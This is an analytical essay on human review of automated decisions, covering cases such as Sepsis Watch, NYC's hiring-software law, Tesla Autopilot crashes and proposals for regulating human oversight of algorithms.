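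**Authority.** From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the result. The EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A regulator would not have found these limits on the advisers' authority by reading only the rules.

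Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County needed permission to override some of the scores they were given, and they still overrode them. So having to consult a supervisor doesn't necessarily destroy a reviewer's independence. How the supervisor responds may matter more. Züger and colleagues found that fear of blame, which the EDPS also describes, can make staff less willing to depart from a recommendation.

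**Independent judgement.** A reviewer who sees the system's score first may never form her own opinion. Some radiology departments therefore encourage doctors to reach an initial judgement before the system shows them its answer. This should reduce automation bias, and it also leaves a useful record. If a recruiter writes down her view of 100 applicants and changes it every time the software disagrees, her employer can see that her review adds nothing. But reviewers have to do the whole job themselves, so the software saves no time.

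Final approval rates are much weaker evidence of whether reviewers catch errors. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess how much danger victims of domestic violence face, and an outside audit found that officers accepted its recommendations 95% of the time. Their value as reviewers depends on whether the system was wrong in most of the remaining 5%.

A second reviewer can help, but the effect depends on how the employer combines the two opinions. Suppose two recruiters each catch half of the software's 200 errors and wrongly overturn 3% of its correct decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the employer changes a decision only when both recruiters disagree with the software, the final decisions include 159 errors. If one recruiter's disagreement is enough, they include 629, because each recruiter adds her own mistakes. The AI Act's rule for biometric identification works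 the second way, since one officer's doubt is enough to stop the police acting on a match. That makes sense for avoiding wrongful arrests, but the police will also miss more of the people they are looking for.

Two recruiters who see the same misleading summary will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figures would be less tidy. The EDPS distinguishes between a second person checking the first one's decision and two people deciding at the same time without knowing each other's view. The latter keeps their judgements more separate.

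**Aims.** The European experiment on discrimination suggests that reviewers can have everything else on this list and still fail to protect anyone. Employers influence reviewers' aims through pay and promotion as well as through what they say. Züger and colleagues note that a loan officer may be more cautious if her bonus depends on accurate forecasts than if it depends on how much she lends. Neither bonus rewards her for noticing that the system treats two similar applicants differently. The EDPS recommends training in ethics and a workplace where staff can override the system without fear of punishment. It offers little evidence that training alone would be enough, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would.

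### Testing the reviewer

Airports already test reviewers while they work. Threat Image Projection adds fictional weapons or bombs to X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable moments. The screener has to spot them, and she finds out immediately whether she did. This counteracts the boredom of searching for something that almost never appears, and gives her feedback that ordinary work can't provide.

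An employer could do the same with hiring software by slipping in applications from fictional people whom the software appears to have rejected for bad reasons, such as a career break. The share the recruiter rescues would be an estimate of *d* in the error formula. Fictional applicants rejected for good reasons would provide an estimate of *f*. Both estimates would be only as good as the invented cases, and a recruiter who knew about the test might read more carefully for a while. But with both figures and a reasonable estimate of how often the software is wrong, the employer could calculate whether the recruiter's review reduces errors.

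## Who gains and who is blamed when a person is put in the loop?

An organisation can gain from putting a person in the loop even if she catches none of the system's errors. When a law imposes requirements only on decisions that software makes alone, adding a person may let the organisation avoid them, which Crootof and colleagues call regulatory arbitrage. The organisation also has somebody to blame if something goes wrong.

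### The American exemption for medical software

In the United States, software that counts as a medical device generally has to go through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before anyone can sell it, which takes time and money. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some "clinical decision support" software, which gives health professionals information or advice about a patient. The software has to meet four conditions:

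1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

The last two conditions put a human in the loop, but they depend on what the developer intends. Crootof and colleagues point out that the statute doesn't require a person to actually take part in the decision. Software that explains every recommendation clearly could therefore keep its exemption in a hospital where nobody has time to read the explanations.

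In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched Sepsis Watch, which estimated each emergency patient's risk of sepsis every hour. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can kill quickly. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team reviewed the patients the system flagged and phoned the emergency staff, who decided on treatment. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, write that the project team "worked closely with regulatory officials" to ensure that Sepsis Watch qualified as decision support and not as a diagnostic device.

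The nurse had a real role, but it is unclear whether the system met the fourth condition. Duke's clinical leaders accepted a model that was harder to interpret because it predicted better, reasoning that sepsis has many causes and that the treatment is largely the same for all of them. A nurse could look at the patient's temperature, blood tests and history and judge for herself whether he had sepsis, but she couldn't so easily find out why the model had scored him as high-risk. Whether she could "review the basis" for the recommendation depends on whether the phrase means assessing the patient or understanding the model's score, and the FDA had not yet issued final guidance on the question.

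The FDA has since taken most sepsis alarms out of the exemption. Its 2022 guidance moved them from a grey area into regulation, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), keeps that position. The FDA reasons that in an emergency a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. A new system like Sepsis Watch would probably count as a device, even with the same nurse in the same role. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows developers what to expect.

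For less urgent software, the FDA has relaxed its position. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), explains that under the 2022 guidance software had to offer more than one recommendation. Now the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a program that proposes a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider. The change makes rubber-stamping easier, because a doctor who sees only one option can accept it without having to choose between several. But adding unsuitable drugs to the list to keep an exemption wouldn't have helped patients either.

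Cooley also objects that the FDA cites only one article, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. This criticism of the guidance is fair, but later research, such as the 2023 mammogram experiment, gives the concern better support.

For several years, the FDA's stricter reading changed the legal status of sepsis software much more than hospitals' use of it. *Strengthening the use of artificial intelligence within healthcare delivery organizations* (2024) reported that the software remained in broad, routine use in American hospitals although no commercially available system had FDA clearance. It found no public record of the FDA acting against a hospital for using one. The FDA authorised its first AI tool for sepsis, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, that same year. In May 2026 it cleared Bayesian Health's tool, the first that monitors patients continuously, according to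 MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026).

The FDA may eventually rely less on a single dividing line. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper's framework considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that approach in principle.

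### What an employer saves by staying outside Article 22

In Europe, an employer whose decisions fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR avoids its restrictions and the duty to offer rejected applicants a human review. An invented example illustrates the incentive. An employer uses software to reject 9,900 of 10,000 applicants. If it accepts that Article 22 applies and 5% of those rejected ask for a review, the reviews will take 165 hours at 20 minutes each. To stay outside Article 22 honestly, it needs a recruiter to consider every rejection before it takes effect, which will take 495 hours at three minutes each. A recruiter who just clicks "approve" every five seconds will finish in under 14 hours.

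On these figures, an honest employer would do better to accept that Article 22 applies and review only the cases of people who ask. Adding a reviewer saves time only if her review is a token one. A token review doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22, so the employer gains nothing legally, but in practice it still saves time until somebody investigates.

Public bodies in the United States have a different reason to add a person. Courts have struck down some automated decisions for unfair procedure, and Crootof and colleagues argue that human involvement makes decisions harder to challenge on those grounds. They cite a Texas case in which teachers successfully argued that a secret formula for scoring their performance violated their right to due process. If a head teacher had signed off each score, the process would have looked more like an ordinary personnel decision, even though she couldn't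 have explained the formula either.

Organisations do not always want a person in the loop. People are slow and expensive, and Crootof and colleagues expect companies to remove them where the law does not address human involvement. Share-trading algorithms act in millionths of a second, so having a person approve each trade would defeat their purpose. YouTube took down more than 6.1 million videos in the first three months of 2020, about 5.7 million of them after automated flagging. A company has a reason to add a token reviewer only when employing one costs less than complying with the rule that the reviewer helps it avoid.

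### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried to regulate hiring software that people use alongside their own judgement. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of such software each year and publish a summary. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* explains that employers must also notify applicants, who can request an alternative.

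The law covers an "automated employment decision tool". This is a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, that produces a simplified output such as a score, classification or recommendation. The law applies only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion.

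The city's rules define "substantially assist" more narrowly than the phrase suggests. The employer has to rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other single criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, the interview 40% and the CV 20% is therefore not covered by the law, but would be if the score counted for 41% and the interview for 39%. Few recruiters could say which of these weightings describes how they think, and the employer is the first to judge which one applies.

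For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found published audits from 18 employers and the required notices from 13.

These numbers can't prove mass evasion, although they look like it, and the study's title refers to the reason. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such software, or use it in a way that falls outside the definition. Someone looking at the website can't tell which is true. An employer may also have changed its process so that the score no longer outweighs everything else, which would be lawful avoidance and might give applicants somewhat more human attention.

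Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This ratio compares the rate at which software selects one group with the rate for the group it selects most often. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers commonly treat a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign. Most hiring software in New York may score above 0.8, but an employer with a poor result has an obvious reason to decide that its recruiters make the decisions and that it has nothing to publish.

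A later audit, published in December 2025 by the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found stronger signs of non-compliance. The city agency that enforces the law had found one problem among 32 companies, whereas the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to Risk Template's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Enforcement was "ineffective", according to the audit, as quoted in the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reproduced by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The agency has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, write Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

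The Comptroller's figures show that the city missed likely violations, but not how many employers used a recruiter's involvement to stay outside the law. The 17 instances were only potential violations, and the count doesn't separate cases involving that reason from others. To find out, an inspector would have to establish inside the companies how much weight each recruiter gave the score.

### Responsible without being in control

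The political scientist Ben Wagner calls a process "quasi-automated" if it is effectively automated and a person only rubber-stamps the results. In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), he argues that most rules assume "binary liability", meaning that either a human or a machine must be at fault. The strict rules on automation apply when no human takes part, so they don't cover a quasi-automated process. The rules for people assume that the person had a choice, so whoever rubber-stamps the results is held responsible for a decision she didn't really make.

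One of Wagner's examples is a border police officer whose software picks out airline passengers to search. The officer formally makes the decision, but the EU border agency Frontex estimated that a guard has about 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner thinks an officer is very unlikely to ignore a lead from the system. The officer is personally liable for a mistaken search, while no framework holds the software's developers liable for its errors. Wagner's evidence for how officers behave is thin, since it rests partly on conversations with people familiar with the work, but the mismatch between power and liability doesn't depend on that evidence.

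Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. The person has little time, few qualifications for the task, little support, or incomplete information. She has to adapt to a system that its designers should have adapted to her. She lacks the authority to change decisions, or rarely changes them. She would also bear much of the liability if something went wrong. This last sign is the most original, because it treats heavy personal liability as a clue that the organisation put her there to take the blame. It is also the easiest to misread, since surgeons and pilots carry heavy liability and plainly do more than approve a machine's decisions. It is meaningful only in combination with the other signs.

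His account of the legal gap is too sweeping. European regulators already reject rubber-stamping under Article 22, as he acknowledges, so the gap there is mostly in proof and enforcement. Courts can also divide fault between a person and a company, so fault isn't binary. But that requires a lawsuit, and a passenger whom the police search for ten minutes and release is unlikely to start one.

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the human operator nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having limited control over the system. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the company behind it, at the operator's expense.

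Crootof and colleagues add that the human in the loop can also be a legal crumple zone. If an algorithm suggests a wrong diagnosis and a doctor follows it, a court is more likely to hold the doctor liable than the developer, though they note that the law is unsettled. Developers therefore have a reason to sell software that advises doctors rather than software that diagnoses by itself. The doctor's involvement can protect the developer even if she is ineffective, as long as she has enough nominal control to make blaming her seem reasonable.

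The criminal case after the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe fits part of this description. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was watching television and could have done more to prevent the crash, so she wasn't an innocent operator blamed for a machine's failure. But American investigators had also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive, and no court convicted anyone for that.

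### Tesla's Autopilot and the last second

People often illustrate the moral crumple zone with sixteen crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In each crash, a Tesla hit an emergency or road-maintenance vehicle. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reported in June 2022 that Autopilot had on average "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact".

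Nobody can usefully take over a car in under a second. Wagner cites research in which drivers needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control from an automated system and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control. If the system hands over just before impact, the human was, in a narrow sense, driving when the car crashed. Some commentators concluded that Tesla had programmed Autopilot to switch off just before impact so that the company could blame drivers.

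NHTSA did not conclude that. Its figure was an average, so Autopilot may not have switched off within the last second in all sixteen crashes. A system that can no longer handle a situation may switch off late because it detected the danger late. Switching off wouldn't have kept the crashes out of the statistics either, because Tesla counts a crash as involving Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, and NHTSA's reporting order covers the last 30 seconds.

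The regulator's other findings suggest that the drivers had some chance to react. In the crashes for which it had video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven cases with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Eight seconds is plenty of time for a driver who is watching the road with a foot near the brake, but it may not be enough for one who has stopped paying attention because the car usually drives well.

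When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it blamed much of that inattention on the design. It found that Tesla's methods for keeping drivers engaged were too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls, though it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the recall had gone far enough.

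In August 2025, a Miami jury divided the blame in another Autopilot case between the driver and Tesla. The driver had reached for a dropped phone in 2019 and hit a parked car, killing a young woman standing beside it. The jury held him two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

### Is there such a thing as humanwashing?

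Wilson and colleagues, who doubt that the loop metaphor suits automated decisions, accuse writers and sellers of "humanwashing", or mentioning the human in the loop to make a system sound safe while leaving out its possible faults. They model the word on greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are.

Wilson and colleagues support only one of their two claims well. They cite Green's survey and the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues to show that adding a person doesn't reliably improve decisions. This is good evidence that the phrase "human in the loop" shouldn't reassure anyone by itself, but it doesn't show that companies use the phrase to mislead. To show that, they would need a sample of advertisements or policies, and a comparison with what the people in those systems do. They name no offending company. They write that claims about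 the safety of a human in the loop dominate AI-generated search summaries, but they don't report which searches they ran or how many summaries they read. They plan surveys and fieldwork with people who use these systems, which could supply the missing evidence.

They also overstate the legal consequences when they suggest that people lose "any GDPR protection" if a human takes part in a decision. Such a decision may fall outside Article 22, but the rest of the GDPR still applies, as Crootof and colleagues note. The rejected applicant can still ask for a copy of her data and have errors corrected.

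Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has, and to suspect humanwashing if none is evident. The question is useful, but the lack of an evident effect is not enough to justify that suspicion. A hospital that writes "a nurse reviews every alert" may be telling the truth even if it has no data on whether the review helps. The statement becomes misleading if the hospital uses it to suggest that the alerts are safe.

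There is better evidence for the idea outside their paper, in the Amsterdam appeal court's ruling on Uber's fraud team and the ICO's findings about tools that British employers called "decision support". The court and the ICO each compared a claim about human involvement with what happened, which an accusation of humanwashing requires. Neither proved an intention to deceive, since an employer may sincerely believe that its managers read more than they do.

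### When a named person helps

A named decision-maker can also make accountability real. A doctor who approves a treatment can explain her reasons to the patient, and a court or licensing body can question her. If nobody in particular decided, the patient may learn only that the system produced a result. Someone who must defend a decision also has a reason to examine it properly, so removing all liability from reviewers would be a mistake. Wagner thinks liability should rise with control, so that people with little control don't have to carry much.

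European aviation has a workable version of this. A 2014 EU regulation on incident reporting calls for a "just culture", in which organisations don't punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but don't tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. By that standard, a recruiter who misses a good applicant shouldn't be blamed if she has only 20 seconds per file, but should be if she has enough time and never opens the files.

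But responsibility doesn't always require a person in the loop. Crootof and colleagues note that IDx-DR, a rare medical system that makes a diagnosis without a doctor, is covered by malpractice insurance for that reason. A patient harmed by the system can at least seek compensation from the insurance, which may help him more than being able to blame a nurse who had no real control over the result.

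Some organisations add reviewers because they expect better decisions. An earlier alert system at Duke had produced so many alarms that staff grew tired of them, and it hadn't improved patients' outcomes. The team behind Sepsis Watch therefore sent its alerts to the rapid response nurses, who already had experience with deteriorating patients, and designed the screens with them. Sendak and colleagues describe more than two years of preparation, and a hospital that wanted only a legal exemption could have got one more easily.

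MemorialCare, a Californian hospital group, uses Bayesian Health's tool. James Leo, a chief medical officer there, told MedCity News that mortality is 3.6 percentage points lower when clinicians engage with an alert, and that patients get antibiotics in half the time when clinicians engage within the first hour. If the alerts caused that difference in mortality, they would prevent about 36 deaths for every 1,000 such patients. But Leo's hospitals chose the tool, and clinicians may respond more readily to patients who are easier to diagnose or to save. A trial that assigned alerts at random would better test how many of those lives the clinicians' response saved.

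## What could regulators define and regulate instead?

Regulators could state what they want the person in the loop to achieve, classify the people in the loop by what they can change, or regulate the whole system around those people. In Britain, judges could also ask what an official knew about the software before relying on it. Each approach would affect an employer whose software rejects job applicants differently, and none would help every applicant.

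### Saying what the person is for

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to start with the human's purpose, because nobody can tell whether a reviewer is succeeding without knowing what she is there to do. They list nine possible roles and don't claim the list is complete. A recruiter who works with hiring software would have a very different job depending on the role.

| Role | What the recruiter would do | What she would need |
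|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Find and reverse wrong or biased rejections | The full file, enough time and the power to reinstate an applicant |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the software when it fails | A way to stop it, and enough practice to hire without it |
| Justificatory | Give the applicant reasons | Insight into why the software rejected her, but not the power to change the result |
| Dignitary | Treat the applicant as a person | Time for her, and ideally a chance to hear her side |
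| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Real control, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | Only to be there |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Only to take time |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that software might replace | Only to be employed |
| Interface | Help applicants use the software and pass on its results | Knowledge of the system and an ability to explain it |

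The corrective role covers three tasks. A reviewer may fix a plain mistake, such as the software misreading a CV. She may adjust a result that suits most people but not the person being assessed, as a doctor would if a risk estimate assumed blood transfusions and the patient was a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse them. She may also reject a score that is statistically accurate but repeats past discrimination.

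One person often has several roles, and those roles can compete for her time. Suppose the recruiter has 16 hours for 950 rejections. To correct as many errors as possible, she might spend ten minutes on each of the 96 most doubtful cases. To show every applicant the same respect, she would give each about a minute and would probably catch fewer errors. A law that requires only "human review" doesn't specify which approach her employer should choose.

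Holding someone accountable for a decision can also discourage her from correcting an algorithm's mistakes. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe opioids. The company behind one of these, NarxCare, insists that its score doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Researchers worry that the tool mistakes cancer patients for people who go from doctor to doctor to collect drugs, and the risk of prosecution gives doctors a strong reason not to correct that mistake.

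People who want to protect jobs often say that they want to prevent errors, and sometimes they want both. If the aim is accuracy, a better algorithm might achieve it with fewer staff, but lawmakers won't consider that option while people present concerns about jobs as concerns about errors.

A stated purpose can also show that a human reviewer is the wrong remedy. Crootof and colleagues give the example of police facial recognition. If lawmakers fear wrongful arrests, a reviewer might help, provided that the police buy only software that meets a minimum standard of accuracy, train the reviewer and protect her job if she reports problems. But a reviewer will do almost nothing to address the fear that the technology gives the police too much power.

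It is hard to get organisations to say honestly why they involve a human. An employer won't declare that it hired a recruiter to take the blame. Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter scrutiny for organisations that describe the role accurately, and fines or a presumption of bad faith for those that don't. That could work when the recruiter's job is to correct errors, because a regulator can test whether she finds them. A claim that she protects applicants' dignity is much harder to check.

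### Does dignity require a human decision?

In the strong form of the dignity argument, a decision by software reduces a person to data, and a human decision is more respectful simply because a human made it. In the weak form, the human matters because of what she does, such as listening to an objection.

In his lecture *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, gives reasons that go beyond accuracy. A hearing may give the decision-maker useful information, but he also values "the subjective experience of being listened to by a fellow human being". He adds that software usually predicts the future from past behaviour, whereas people can break their habits. For example, an applicant who left three jobs within a year may have decided to stay in the next one.

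In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, tests whether such arguments can support a general right. He considers four possible grounds: that human decisions are more accurate overall, that people have an interest in taking part and offering reasons, that machines don't reason about individuals, and that automated decisions have harmful effects on society. He concludes that none justifies a general right. He writes about decisions by the state, but much of his argument also applies to private employers.

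Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, predictions are well calibrated if they match the results. For example, if software gives 100 applicants an 80% chance each of doing well, about 80 of them do. Huq's right also includes due process, privacy and equality. He would rule out machine decisions that involve moral judgement, and those where there is nothing suitable to predict. For example, he thinks employers should stop using machines to evaluate employees if no good measure of job performance exists.

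That would be a serious problem for software that learned to predict promotion within three years, since promotion is a poor measure of good work. Huq's approach would require the employer to find a better measure or give up the software, while a right to a human decision would let it keep the software and hire a recruiter to look at the results.

Huq also gives an example that supports the other side. An Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Better calibration might have made such errors rarer, but it would not have helped Taylor if the check had still wrongly flagged her.

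It is also hard to see how a rejected applicant could enforce Huq's right, because she knows about only one decision and calibration has to be measured across thousands. Even the employer can measure it only for the people it hires. If the software gives each of 950 rejected applicants a 10% chance of doing well, the prediction is that 95 of them would have succeeded, but nobody can find out whether the true number was 95 or 400.

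Huq's argument defeats the strong form of the dignity argument as a basis for requiring a human everywhere. A recruiter who spends a minute on a file and never contacts the applicant hasn't listened to her. The weak form still holds, but it supports giving applicants a right to be heard if they want one, not requiring somebody to approve every rejection.

### Gates and switches

Regulators could also replace the loop categories with clearer ones. Baum and Laux define a human in the loop as someone whose contribution the process needs to produce an output. They compare this person to a gate. A human on the loop is more like a switch, because the system produces outputs without her but she can prevent, change or override them.

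A recruiter is a gate if no rejection leaves the employer until she clicks "approve". She is a switch if each rejection goes out after 24 hours unless she intervenes. An inspector could find out which she is by asking whether rejections still go out when she is ill. That is much easier to establish than whether her involvement is "meaningful".

The test is easy partly because it doesn't measure how well the recruiter does the job. A recruiter who approves everything without reading it still counts as a gate. Baum and Laux accept this and treat human oversight as a separate, more demanding standard. An overseer must be properly prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Baum and Laux classify oversight as a role on the loop and argue that a capable switch may protect people better than a gate who rubber-stamps decisions.

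They also distinguish people on the loop by when they can act:

- **Synchronous:** the recruiter can change a rejection before it takes effect. This includes checking a batch that the employer holds back until the evening.
- **Asynchronous:** she studies last month's rejections and has the software adjusted for the next round.
- **Anticipatory:** she sets limits in advance, for example by forbidding the software to reject anyone because of a career break.

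Only synchronous control can change the decision on a particular applicant before it takes effect. The other two kinds of control can protect many later applicants, including some whose files no recruiter would have had time to read. Baum and Laux think limits set in advance may remain practical for AI agents that act too quickly for anyone to follow.

Setting limits differs from ordinary design because the person sets them for a particular workplace, while the system is in service, and can revise them after seeing the results. A manager who sets the hiring threshold at 60 and reviews it every month is therefore on the loop, although the single-decision definition excludes her. The engineer who chose the training data before the product went on sale is still not on the loop.

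A recruiter may be both gate and overseer, so she has to check a process she is part of. Baum and Laux suggest having someone else look for patterns across many decisions, or showing the recruiter where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They also warn that using a system can shape how people think. After two years with the software, a recruiter may come to see career breaks the way it scores them, and so find less to object to even when she takes her time.

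Regulators using these categories would still have to decide which decision matters. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only with the driver's confirmation but chooses its own route unless she overrides it. She acts as a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. Similarly, a recruiter might act as a gate for job offers but have no part in automatic rejections. Unless the law specified which step needs a human, the employer could truthfully report having a human in the loop. The standard for oversight is also vague. Baum and Laux acknowledge that nobody has established how much risk reduction is enough.

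### Counting the questions that matter

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by how a person's answers enter the computation. It uses the "oracle machine" from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source called the oracle, which in this model is the human, and continue with the answer.

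A question counts as "real" only if the answer can affect which results are possible. If the software prompts a recruiter for comments but doesn't use them, the question isn't real. An option to stop the process doesn't count either, because stopping produces no result.

This gives three types of arrangement. In "trivial monitoring", the person answers no real questions and can only let the software finish or stop it. The software computes a total function, so every input already has a result that she can't alter. In "endpoint action", she answers one real question at the end, and her answer becomes the result. This corresponds to a many-one reduction in mathematics. In "involved interaction", she answers more than one question, and nobody may know beforehand how many. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

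A route planner can work in all three ways. It can offer the driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several to choose from, or plan the journey with her step by step.

The different schemes don't always agree about the same recruiter:

| Arrangement | Single-decision definition | Gate or switch | Computational type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection goes out until the recruiter approves it, and she can only approve it or stop the process | In the loop | Gate (in the loop) | Trivial monitoring |
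| A rejection goes out after 24 hours unless she changes it to an interview | In the loop | Switch (on the loop) | Endpoint action |
| The software names five candidates and waits for her to choose one | In the loop | Gate (in the loop) | Endpoint action |
| The software asks about gaps in a CV, waits while she phones the applicant, recalculates and asks again | In the loop | Gate (in the loop) | Involved interaction |
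| A manager resets the threshold each month after studying the results | Not in the loop | Switch (on the loop) | Probably none of the three |

The recruiter in the top row shows why the choice of scheme matters. Baum and Laux put her in the loop because nothing happens without her approval. Chiodo and colleagues associate her role, trivial monitoring, with being on the loop, because she can only prevent a result. The second classification is more informative for the applicant, since this recruiter has no way to offer the applicant an interview.

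Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety. Each real question reveals something about what the software is doing, so one large opaque process becomes several smaller ones. But they also claim that arrangements that are easier to explain unavoidably make it harder to say who is responsible.

The hiring example makes the claim plausible. If the recruiter makes one choice at the end, everyone knows who decided, but not necessarily why the software gave her those five names. If she and the software instead exchange thirty questions and answers, the record explains much more, but it may be impossible to tell whether the applicant lost the job because of the recruiter's sixth answer or the software's next calculation.

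"Unavoidable" still seems too strong, because responsibility doesn't depend only on who caused what. A law can make the employer responsible for the result no matter how many questions the software asked. The simpler arrangements make responsibility clear but may also assign it unfairly, as Chiodo and colleagues recognise when they warn against making the human a scapegoat.

The formal model has practical limits too. Its creators admit that it is hard to prove that an arrangement isn't equivalent to a simpler one, or that the software doesn't ignore or even reverse a person's answers. Very different jobs can also be mathematically equivalent. Twenty yes-or-no questions are in principle the same as one choice from a list of 2²⁰ options, but no recruiter could read a list of more than a million. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also suggests that more interaction doesn't guarantee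 better decisions.

### Regulating the whole system

Crootof and colleagues would go beyond definitions and regulate the person, the machine and the organisation together. They point to three American industries where regulators already do this, using research on how people work with machines.

The rules for railways are the most detailed. Designers of systems that stop a train automatically must allow for an operator's imperfect memory and limited ability to process information. They must keep her actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, warn her before she needs to act, and tell her what the automation did and why. Screens may use no more than seven colours and must show urgent information in the centre of her view. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with what happened.

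Nuclear regulation puts less in the rules and more in guidance. After the Three Mile Island accident, certain applicants for permission to build a reactor had to design control rooms according to the latest research on human factors. The regulator's guidelines on screens, alarms and workstations are 563 pages long. For some medical devices, the FDA requires manufacturers to test whether the intended users can operate them effectively. Its guidance is more general because a device may be used in a dark room, a noisy ward or a moving ambulance.

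Similar rules for hiring software could require the developer to test it with recruiters who have a normal workload. If the developer assumed that recruiters would catch half of the wrong rejections, it would have to record that figure and check it later. The employer might have to limit how many files recruiters review per hour and ensure that nobody loses a bonus for reinstating applicants. A regulator could then act before the first rejection, and could examine the developer's tests and the employer's policies as well as the recruiter's conduct.

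Crootof and colleagues concede that such regulation is expensive and may not suit industries less dangerous than the ones they chose, where mistakes can kill people. A 563-page manual might be reasonable for a developer with thousands of customers, but not for an employer with forty applicants. Crootof and colleagues suggest that audits, performance targets, published reasons or a right to contest decisions may sometimes work better than a human in the loop.

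Hiring also lacks the feedback that makes railway regulation work, because a wrongly rejected applicant is much harder to notice than a train that runs through a signal. A regulator could copy the railway practice of recording assumptions, but would need something like planted test applications to check them against.

Regulators also depend on what companies tell them. Boeing misled the American aviation regulator about an automated flight-control system on its 737 Max, so the pilots' training materials didn't explain the system adequately. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Aviation already had an expert regulator that approved aircraft, manuals and training, so regulating the whole system doesn't guarantee safety if the manufacturer controls the information.

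A rule for the whole system can also leave nobody in charge of it. Crootof and colleagues made this objection to the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, which divided duties between the provider and the user. The final Act gives the deployer more duties of its own. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The committee of MPs and peers wants whoever is best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it. That would usually be the developer if a hiring score is biased, and the employer if a workload is impossible.

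### Approval before use

Green would make public agencies justify a system before they adopt it. He calls this a shift from human to institutional oversight. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. It would then have to open the justification to public review and win democratic approval before going ahead.

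A city that wanted to use hiring software would have to explain why an algorithm should predict job performance, and test whether its recruiters could recognise bad rejections. If they couldn't, the city would have to change the system or not use it.

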